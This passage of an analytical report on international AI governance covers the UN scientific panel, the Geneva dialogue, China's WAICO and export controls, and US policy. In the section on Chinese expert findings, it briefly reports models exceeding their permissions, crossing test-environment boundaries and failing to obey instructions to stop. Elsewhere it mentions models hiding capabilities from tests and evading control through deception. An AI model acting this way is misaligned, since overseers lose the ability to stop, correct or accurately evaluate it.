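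The panel also describes a feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and on one set of research-engineering tasks, agents beat human researchers on work lasting up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour work. If AI speeds up AI development, capabilities may pull further ahead of the methods for controlling them. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. The panel cites forecasters who expect this process to accelerate progress, but it does not endorse a date.

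The members wrote that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but that the extent of the danger remains "poorly understood". They could not say whether AI's gains on particular tasks will lead to faster economic growth. They counted more than 40 types of existing governance instruments but found little evidence on whether these have any effect.

### Who has the computing power

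Section 2.2 of the report concerns concentration, and it supplied the figures that governments quoted most in Geneva.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China had 15 percent of the computing power but produced about a third of the notable models, so a country's share of the hardware is an imperfect guide to what its developers can build. The computing power figures also cover only clusters that researchers know about.

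The concentration is greater further up the supply chain. According to the panel, three companies each have at least 80 percent of the world market for one step: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making those chips, and Nvidia for designing AI chips. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025, so they make most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

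The panel treats this concentration mainly as a problem, because most countries depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt", and a supplier can threaten to withdraw access. For frontier safety, though, concentration has an advantage. If 90 percent of the known computing power is in two countries, their two governments could do a great deal for safety together. Bringing in the other 191 members of the United Nations makes the process fairer but adds little control over the hardware.

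### Two reports and one phrase

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full report in a series that began after the Bletchley summit, had addressed many of the same topics five months earlier.

| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| People | More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed |
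| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Benefits, risks and effects, from cyberattacks to farming, languages and children's rights |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |

The earlier report covers technical risk in more depth, while the UN report includes more about people whom frontier research tends to overlook. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The UN report also has a standing that the earlier report lacks, because the panel behind it answers to the General Assembly, where every UN member state is represented.

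The two reports largely agree on the dangers of frontier AI, and participants in a July meeting that Brookings summarised saw this as part of a growing convergence between forums. But the reports are not independent confirmations, because Bengio chairs both and the UN panel cites the earlier report for several of its central claims, including the one about developer goodwill.

The UN panel also took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's team, which used it in its first full report in January 2025 and again in 2026. The dilemma is that governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. The panel uses the phrase three times and cites the 2026 report as the source in section 3.7.

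The panel's executive summary omits the risk that an early rule can be a bad one. It mentions only that policymakers need evidence to decide, and that by the time it exists "it might be too late". The United Nations (2026) press release, which calls the problem an "evidence challenge", also mentions only the risk of acting too late. So does Dickinson's *AI explained*, a guide for the public on the UN's news site, whose full title includes the claim that the world needs to act now. A dilemma that made the decision hard is now presented as a reason to hurry. Hurrying may be justified, but the dilemma doesn't justify it without some estimate of how much harm would come from a bad early rule and how much from acting too late.

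### How far AI could move between two meetings

The panel's best-known figure is that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel cites a study by the evaluation group METR. A chart in the report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024.

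Ten months separate the first Dialogue, in July 2026, from the second, in May 2027. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then over ten months it grows by a factor of 2^(10/*d*):

- With a doubling time of seven months, 2^(10/7) is about 2.7.
- With a doubling time of four months, 2^(10/4) is about 5.7.

If the trend continues, an agent that could handle a task of one working day at the first meeting would have a successor that could handle one of 2.7 to 5.7 working days by the second. Bengio told the Geneva meeting that nobody could predict the future, but that there was "currently no sign of slowdown".

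This does not mean that AI will be 2.7 to 5.7 times as dangerous, because task length measures how much work an agent can do, and most long tasks are harmless. A person might need a month to convert an old payroll system to a new programming language, but only a minute to delete a hospital's records. METR's headline figure is also the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time. That success rate is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for someone who needs the job done properly.

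Risk also depends on who has the model, what the safeguards stop, and whether defenders have the same tool. It could fall while task length rises if safeguards improve, or rise faster than task length if some dangerous project becomes possible only once an agent can work unsupervised for a week. The figure does show that evidence goes out of date quickly. Task length will double once or twice between the panel's annual reports, and a test that fitted the agents of July 2026 may be far too short for those of May 2027. The briefs the panel plans to publish between annual reports should help with this.

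### What it costs to wait

Some invented numbers can illustrate the evidence dilemma. Suppose that strict rules for frontier models do 10 units of harm to society, through paperwork and delayed benefits, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and nobody has acted, the harm is 200 units. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real.

A government loses 10 if it acts now and an average of 200*p* if it waits. Acting therefore leads to a smaller average loss when 200*p* is more than 10, or *p* is above 5 percent.

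But rules rarely work perfectly. If early rules prevent only half of the harm, the expected loss is 10 + 100*p* from acting now and still 200*p* from waiting. Acting now is better only when *p* is above 10 percent.

Both results assume that a government that waits learns nothing until it is too late. If good evidence is certain to arrive in time, the government can wait, find out whether the danger is real, and adopt the rules only if it is. With rules that work perfectly, waiting costs 10*p* on average, compared with 10 for adopting them immediately, so waiting is better unless the danger is certain.

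The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the rules work perfectly and the evidence has a chance *q* of arriving in time, acting now is better when *p* is above 10/(200 − 190*q*). If the rules prevent only half the harm, no matter when a government adopts them, the threshold is 10/(100 − 90*q*).

| Chance that good evidence arrives in time | Act now if the chance of harm is above (rules prevent all of it) | Act now if the chance of harm is above (rules prevent half of it) |
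|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 34% | 53% |
| 100% | Better to wait | Better to wait |

Two people who agree on how likely the danger is can still disagree about whether to act if only one of them expects a clear warning. The panel's section on testing is relevant because a clear and timely warning is less likely if models can hide their capabilities and tests become outdated within months. That would strengthen the case for acting early.

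The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of better evidence. If a danger has an 8 percent chance of being real and the rules work perfectly, acting now costs 10, while waiting without new evidence costs 16 on average. Waiting with an even chance of timely evidence costs 8.4 on average, which is 1.6 less than acting now, so a government should be willing to spend up to 1.6 on a testing programme that provides that chance. Some early rules, such as a duty to report incidents, cost little and also produce evidence, so governments can act and learn at the same time.

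This all depends on numbers that nobody has. If the rules cost 40 instead of 10, the first threshold rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. Someone who thinks regulation would hold back cures for diseases will put the cost even higher.

### Does capability set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that rapid improvements in AI models need not bring rapid effects, because the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they call societal resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from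 it, the most neglected defence.

Much of the UN panel's own evidence supports their view. Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Danish data show almost no effect of AI on jobs, hours or wages so far. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the screening saved the sight of thousands because clinics already existed to treat them. METR's task lengths come from software work, where a computer can often check whether the result is right.

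The best reply is that doing harm requires much less organisational change than doing good. A hospital has to retrain its staff, but a criminal needs only a model and a target. The panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found many previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks in 2026. One of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With the help of such models it fixed 423 in April 2026. (For much of this the panel had to rely on what Anthropic and Mozilla published, which illustrates its complaint about who holds the information.)

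This reply works for cyberattacks and perhaps for biological weapons, but it is a much weaker argument for governments to hurry over jobs or schools. Even on cyberattacks, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a point, because a fix protects nobody until someone installs it, and hospitals and town councils are slow to do so. If attackers can move as fast as the models allow while slow organisations hold defenders back, then resilience is the area most in need of more effort.

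Resilience also raises the threshold for strict early rules in the worked example, from 5 percent to 10 percent if better backups and faster repairs cut the possible damage from 200 to 100. Governments can start building resilience without agreeing on how likely the danger is. But poorer countries have less capacity to withstand an attack and often rely on foreign software, as the panel points out, so arguing for resilience partly means arguing for international help.

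### "Do not wait"

Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel released its report on 1 July, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He argued that if AI keeps advancing before governments and the public have agreed on common rules, they will lose influence over where it leads. This argument is about who decides, so it would hold even if AI turned out to be fairly safe.

Five days later he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva by warning that AI was advancing "at runaway speed". He drew three warnings from the panel's work, about speed, the concentration of power, and the loss of a shared truth. He said that "we cannot vibe code the future of humanity", using the term for letting AI write software without checking it closely.

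His proposals were nonbinding but more specific than most of what the summits had produced. He wanted common methods for evaluating frontier systems and a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. He also wanted AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land use. His proposed child safety pledge would commit companies to proving that a system is safe before children can use it, allowing no sexual images of children, and connecting a child in distress to a real person.

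Bengio went further than the report he was presenting. He said there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, and that commercial and geopolitical interests were setting the direction. He called this path "seriously dangerous" and told member states that they needed "to wake up". He rightly marked the judgement about danger as his own opinion, but an audience can easily mistake a chair's views for the panel's findings.

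### What governments said in Geneva

Almost thirty people spoke in the first session for governments, most of them about access. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said that AI was "first and foremost a development issue". She asked for money, technology and lasting support for institutions. She said the panel's report had confirmed concerns that developing countries had long been raising. She was referring to the report's findings on concentration and did not mention those on control.

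Others made the same case with figures. Libya's leader said Africa had fewer than 2 percent of the world's data centres. Costa Rica's minister said Latin America and the Caribbean had attracted 1 percent of global investment in AI. Kenya's minister came closest to connecting access with safety when he warned that countries in the global South would bear "risks and harms they did not create". China's minister backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI and promoted open-source models.

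A few speakers did address frontier risk, though not the ones the history of the summits would suggest. The prime minister of Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of just over a million people, said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority" and called for enforceable, auditable rules. Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks. Luxembourg's prime minister wanted governments to be ready to make binding international rules where voluntary principles fell short, and Spain's minister asked for independent evaluation. France's minister listed five priorities, including child protection, languages and open-source models, but did not include loss of control.

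The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, instead of a minister. She presented AI as a transformative new industry that would bring significant benefits if widely adopted, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). A few weeks earlier, a State Department official had said that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The EU's representative called the meeting "a unique moment" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), and Brookings reports that he warned against a race to the bottom.

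The consultation before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, had pointed to the same preference. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose to take part, so the results don't show what the public wants. They are better evidence of what governments want. Every state counts equally in the forum, and most of those present build no frontier models and have a great deal to gain from a fund.

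### What the Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended, far more than at any of the summits, though about 30 UN members were absent. Speakers repeatedly said that every country now had a seat at the table. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations also took part.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a declaration for governments to sign. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" the co-chairs saw. The first is that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The others are that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, that human rights and children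 need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions frontier models, loss of control or common tests. The panel had presented the danger to more governments than had ever discussed it together, but what they agreed on was closer to the outcome of the New Delhi summit than to that of the Bletchley summit.

Outside opinion was mixed. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) described the meeting as a discussion of "the risks emerging from the widening technological gap", a phrase that presents the gap itself as the danger. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) called it a rare opportunity at a time when other options for cooperation were shrinking. Some participants in the Brookings meeting thought the panel's report had extended the UN's work beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion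 abstract and worried about what would happen when the UN's leadership changed.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the panel will present its first comprehensive report there. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only that one further meeting. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue's mandate, the panel will still be producing reports after the forum for discussing them has ended.

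## China's case for global AI governance

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters. In Geneva, China's minister had backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out.

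Chinese leaders have argued since 2023 that AI's risks need a global response. Much of what they say about the dangers is consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed and which attributed the risks to capabilities that nobody fully understood. The main difference is that Chinese leaders also blame other governments for keeping the technology to themselves.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

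Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that AI came with "hard-to-predict risks and challenges that require global response".

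The safety proposals in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are similar to Britain's. China asks for testing based on levels of risk, joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and AI that "always remains under human control". It also asks major countries to be prudent with military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration does not cover.

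The proposals on sovereignty are more distinctively Chinese. China wants AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". It also wants all countries, whatever their social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. These proposals would protect small states from bullying, as well as the Communist Party, which could treat a foreign chatbot's criticism of one-party rule as interference.

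China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Both criticisms are clearly aimed at the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, is milder. It omits the complaint about exclusive groups and calls only for efforts to "reduce and remove technology barriers". One of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and most of the others concern industry, data, computing power and help for poorer countries. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*).

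Xi attended the next Shanghai conference in person, a day after the WAICO signing. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he revived the complaint about other governments. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and said that developing AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also said that because AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", he wanted effective oversight and a global framework "at an early date", though he wanted the framework to rest on consensus, which takes time.

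| Text | Problem | Cause blamed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | "Unpredictable risks" and unequal access | Exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | Equal rights, open-source technology, human control, talks on an institution within the UN framework |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "Unprecedented risks" and an AI divide | Technology barriers; no culprit suggested | Shared infrastructure and data, risk testing, the UN's Panel and Dialogue |
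| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Loss of control, misuse and a widening divide | Speed, and an overstretched idea of national security | Early-warning systems, training for developing countries, WAICO |
| WAICO agreement, proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | Unequal access to AI | None in the official summaries | A permanent organisation to support developing countries |

Chinese officials argue roughly as follows, though not in these steps. AI's risks reach every country, so every country should help write the rules. Because states are sovereign, the rules need broad consent and can't be set by a small group of countries. A country without AI can neither benefit from it nor check whether it is safe, so a fair system must also spread the technology. By this reasoning, anyone who blocks that spread harms both development and security.

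China's claim that the risks of AI are shared is close to what Guterres says. Its inference that the technology should therefore be shared is weak. A country does need some technology of its own to test a model, but if the most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon, distributing them widely adds to the danger. China starts from many of the same risks as Belfield but asks for nearly the opposite of the treaty he sketched, which would deny advanced chips to countries without certified safety rules.

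### An organisation outside the UN

For a year after Li's proposal, no country formally announced that it would join WAICO, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and WAICO by then had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

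The agreement requires ratification by states, which gives it a stronger legal form than any declaration from the AI summits. It creates an organisation, but nothing in the official summaries suggests that members accept limits on the AI they build. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

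In 2023 China had supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. Building one outside the UN is a change of position, although China could fairly reply that American opposition made a UN agency unlikely. Guterres seemed to accept the change. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation is open to all countries, but with 38 members and a headquarters in Shanghai, it will probably look like the kind of group China objects to.

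### How far officials accept frontier risks

Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable". In *Forum*, a set of comments by China specialists for Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati notes that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official call for controllable AI may therefore only be a call for government control over what chatbots say.

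Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he said governments had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", and by "inherent" he may have meant flaws in the models themselves, as distinct from what people do with them.

Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, gave human control a broader meaning that includes keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. This concern is closer to the slow handover of decisions described in Britain's 2023 discussion paper than to the fear of a system that resists being switched off.

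The host's summary of the conference was more concrete than the speech. According to the Chair's Statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), advances in frontier AI pose "potential threats to critical infrastructure" in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair asked the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently and fit them with guardrails. The chair also said that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and that developers should make the agents' actions traceable, and called for crisis-management and emergency-response mechanisms "on a global scale".

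Four of the statement's 15 points deal mainly with security, compared with one of 13 in the previous year's plan. The statement also contains far more about frontier risk than the New Delhi declaration. But a chair's statement is easier to write because nobody has to sign it. It contains no thresholds and no tests for dangerous abilities. Ministers had discussed both in Seoul in 2024, in a text that China did not sign.

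### What the experts wrote

The fullest treatment of frontier risk to come out of China is by researchers. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the risks and how well 24 countries had prepared for them. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the large group that produced it. Ó hÉigeartaigh had criticised the Paris summit for neglecting these dangers.

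The report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The conference's founders, as listed in its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) notice, include Alibaba, Tencent, a global association of mobile operators, and two Chinese network bodies, one of which handles cybersecurity emergencies. Conference staff helped write the report, and contributors ranged from Huawei and Baidu to the British Standards Institution. An explanatory note describes the conclusions as scholarly assessments that do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. The report is therefore weak evidence of what the Chinese state believes, though it is good evidence of what experts can publish through a body close to the state.

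Qiao and colleagues divide the risks into five areas and find present pressure greatest in three of them:

- misuse and crime, such as fraud with cloned voices and automated cyberattacks
- information integrity, such as a deepfake video that falsely showed a candidate withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election
- critical systems, where AI errors or attacks could disrupt hospitals, banks or power supplies.

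The other two areas are slow changes to work, education and thinking, and catastrophic or existential risks.

The evidence for this ranking includes a count of media reports. An OECD database recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The trend may be real, but the numbers are unreliable. A year earlier, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report from the same programme, used data from the same OECD monitor and put the 2024 figure at more than 7,900. Qiao and colleagues warn that media coverage and changes in how the OECD collects records can affect the totals. A count of past incidents will also rank catastrophes low, because it cannot include those that have not happened yet.

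The researchers still take catastrophic risk seriously. They write that humanity "currently lacks rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence would stay controllable, and that losing control of it could have existential consequences. They cite cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. In tests by Zeng's institute, some models exceeded their permissions or failed to obey a human instruction to stop. The researchers conclude that it remains uncertain what would trigger a catastrophe and how likely one is.

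The group prioritises risks by urgency and severity. Urgency depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Severity depends on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Frequent but limited harms, such as scams, need a quick response. For urgent risks that could do widespread and irreversible damage, the group says developers should test models before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the models down. It puts advances towards superintelligence in this last category and wants researchers and companies to proceed cautiously until they have established that superintelligence is safe and controllable.

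This is more direct than anything in Xi's speech, and more useful than a simple ranking, because a government can respond to today's fraud without assuming that future systems will be safe. It also gives countries specific reasons to work together. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If one country discovers a fault and doesn't report it, another may be caught unprepared by the same fault a month later. The group proposes comparable safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their promises, and shared incident reports, none of which require countries to agree on who is to blame for the technology gap.

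The 2025 report had been closer to the official line. In it, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised export controls and "technological blockades" as signs of a "zero-sum game mindset" that left less room for cooperation, and proposed a framework centred on the UN. A report from this organisation can't count as separate confirmation of the government's argument, though experts may hold that view independently, as many people outside China do.

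Chinese regulation is less demanding than the experts' advice. Qiao and colleagues list rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, agents, and chatbots that imitate people. A standards committee published the third version of a national safety framework in September 2026. Most of these measures deal with how companies use AI. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models".

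### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, three months after Xi's speech, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters.

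China's commerce ministry said its draft export rules were partly meant to prevent misuse and would leave most AI technology freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through an application programming interface (API), which connects a customer's software over the internet to a model on the developer's computers.

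Some of the proposed export curbs fit the stated aim well. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reported that China would ban exports of 14 technologies altogether, including one for generating and mutating malicious code. Exempting APIs makes sense because a developer can watch for abuse on its own servers and cut off a customer. Exempting technology that is already public is also reasonable, since nobody can recall it.

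Other parts of the draft are harder to explain as protection against misuse. It covers knowledge of how to build a computing cluster, which a fraudster doesn't need. It would also simplify licences for open-source exports, although users can remove safeguards more easily from open models than from others. The outright bans also cover models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category, and there they seem intended to protect secrets.

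The timing also suggests a competitive motive. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs after Kimi K3* (Yang, 2026) reported that Beijing was already considering tighter controls in July, soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model. The July plans would also have restricted foreign purchases of advanced technology start-ups. A foreign buyer might take valuable knowledge abroad, but is not an obvious source of cybercrime or terrorism.

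The draft is awkward for China's argument, whatever the motive. Xi had warned against stretching national security too far, and in October his government cited national security as its reason for the controls, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Under the draft, a company in Nairobi could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API, but might be unable to get a copy to run and adapt on local machines. China has promised equal rights to "develop and use" AI, and the draft would protect the right to use it much better than the right to develop it.

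The contradiction is partial, because the 2025 action plan promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and the exemptions leave a great deal available. The draft could also change before it takes effect. But it shows that Chinese officials turn to the kind of tool they criticise in others when they consider a technology strategically important.

### Influence or sincere concern?

Sceptics think China talks about shared risk to gain influence and keep its access to foreign technology. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the forum, calls WAICO China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Schaefer also describes it as "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its whole range of AI products. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries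 dependent on them.

China's demands fit this reading closely. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it would gain from a rule against technological monopolies. It is also subject to American chip controls, so it would gain from a rule against unilateral coercion. Xi's specific promises in July were all about development, and fairly modest. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years (1,000 a year), AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise money for safety research or access to Chinese models for foreign testers.

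Lu argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while the country's models lagged. Now that these models are near the frontier, China has to show foreign customers and governments that it takes the risks seriously. On this account, officials' new language about risk is partly salesmanship, though Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

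Self-interest is also the first reason to think China's concern is sincere. The Communist Party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power from forming in China, so it has strong reasons to fear a technology that nobody can control. China was already asking for AI to remain under human control in 2023, before its models were close to the frontier, so the demand can't be only a response to recent success. Its domestic rules burden its own companies, and Chinese institutions publish research showing that models disobey instructions to stop. The export draft also appeared while Chinese and American officials were making progress on a system to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, which China would have little reason to work on if its concern were only for show.

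China may both fear losing control of AI and see a chance to gain influence by governing it. It has backed its bid for influence with a new organisation, training places and draft controls, but the evidence for its fear comes mainly from speeches, a chair's statement and the work of experts who don't speak for the state. Its firmest domestic rules address misuse, false content and social order, which the party had reasons to police long before frontier AI.

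Schaefer expects China to expand testing of models before release. If the government required tests for dangerous abilities and shared the results abroad, the case that China is sincere would be much stronger. WAICO could also test models for members that have no laboratories of their own. In November, however, the foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South, as 曹 and 孙 reported. The ministry did not mention testing.

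## The United States between shared risk and national competition

China could found an international AI organisation without the United States, but an agreement on frontier models would achieve little without US participation, because about three-quarters of the known AI computing power is in the United States. The last two US administrations have drawn opposite lessons from the speed of AI progress. Joe Biden's administration treated the most capable models as a danger that governments should manage together, and Donald Trump's treats AI as a race that America has to win, although in practice both have combined the two approaches.

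### Safety tests and allies

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It was aimed at models that could, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, or evade human control through deception. The order based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

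Abroad, the administration sought wide agreement on mild texts. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The resolution left out military uses and dealt more with development than with catastrophic risks. In July the United States joined the consensus on a Chinese resolution about helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In November the network of safety institutes that leaders had planned in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco.

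The same administration also competed hard. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and in its last days it issued the framework on AI exports that Kratsios later attacked in New Delhi. Its cooperation with China on AI was narrow. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

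### AI as a race

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vance repeated that message at the Paris AI summit in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The fullest statement of the new frame is the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), published on 23 July and usually called the AI Action Plan. In terms of Entman's four questions, the problem is that another country might lead in AI, and the causes are red tape at home and China abroad. The standard for judging AI systems is whether they reflect American values and avoid ideological bias. The remedies are fewer rules, more data centres and power stations, tighter chip controls, and exports of complete packages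 of American AI to allies. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The plan accuses many international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or of giving way to Chinese influence. It calls for American diplomats to stay in those bodies and oppose such policies and influence. Kratsios went further at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". By then the administration was also objecting on grounds of sovereignty, to who would make the rules as well as to what they might contain. This helps explain why it later voted against a scientific panel that has no power to make rules.

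Yet the Action Plan covers frontier risk in more detail than the Paris or New Delhi declarations. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also states that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and it calls for the government to test models for these risks and fund research on controlling the models. The day before Kratsios's speech, Trump proposed to the General Assembly an AI system for checking compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. The administration had thus accepted that AI was becoming more capable, that it was poorly understood and that some of its risks were severe, but it still rejected joint rules.

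### The same hurry, the opposite conclusion

The race frame contains an urgency argument of its own:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. The country in front will gain a large and perhaps lasting economic and military advantage.
3. Rules slow down the countries that obey them, and rivals may not obey.
4. Therefore the United States should move quickly and keep out of joint rules.

The first step is also the first premise of the case for international governance. The second is uncertain, because nobody knows how long a lead in AI lasts. In the third, competition is a fact that America must adapt to, whereas Ho, Belfield and others see it as a reason for governments to make a deal.

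A game with made-up payoffs shows how both sides could accept the same facts. Two countries can each race or hold back. A country that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, the gains and losses cancel out. Each country that races also adds an expected harm of *h* to both countries through accidents and misuse.

If *h* is below 10, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gets −2*h*, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both held back. It can therefore be rational for a country to race when there is no agreement and still want one.

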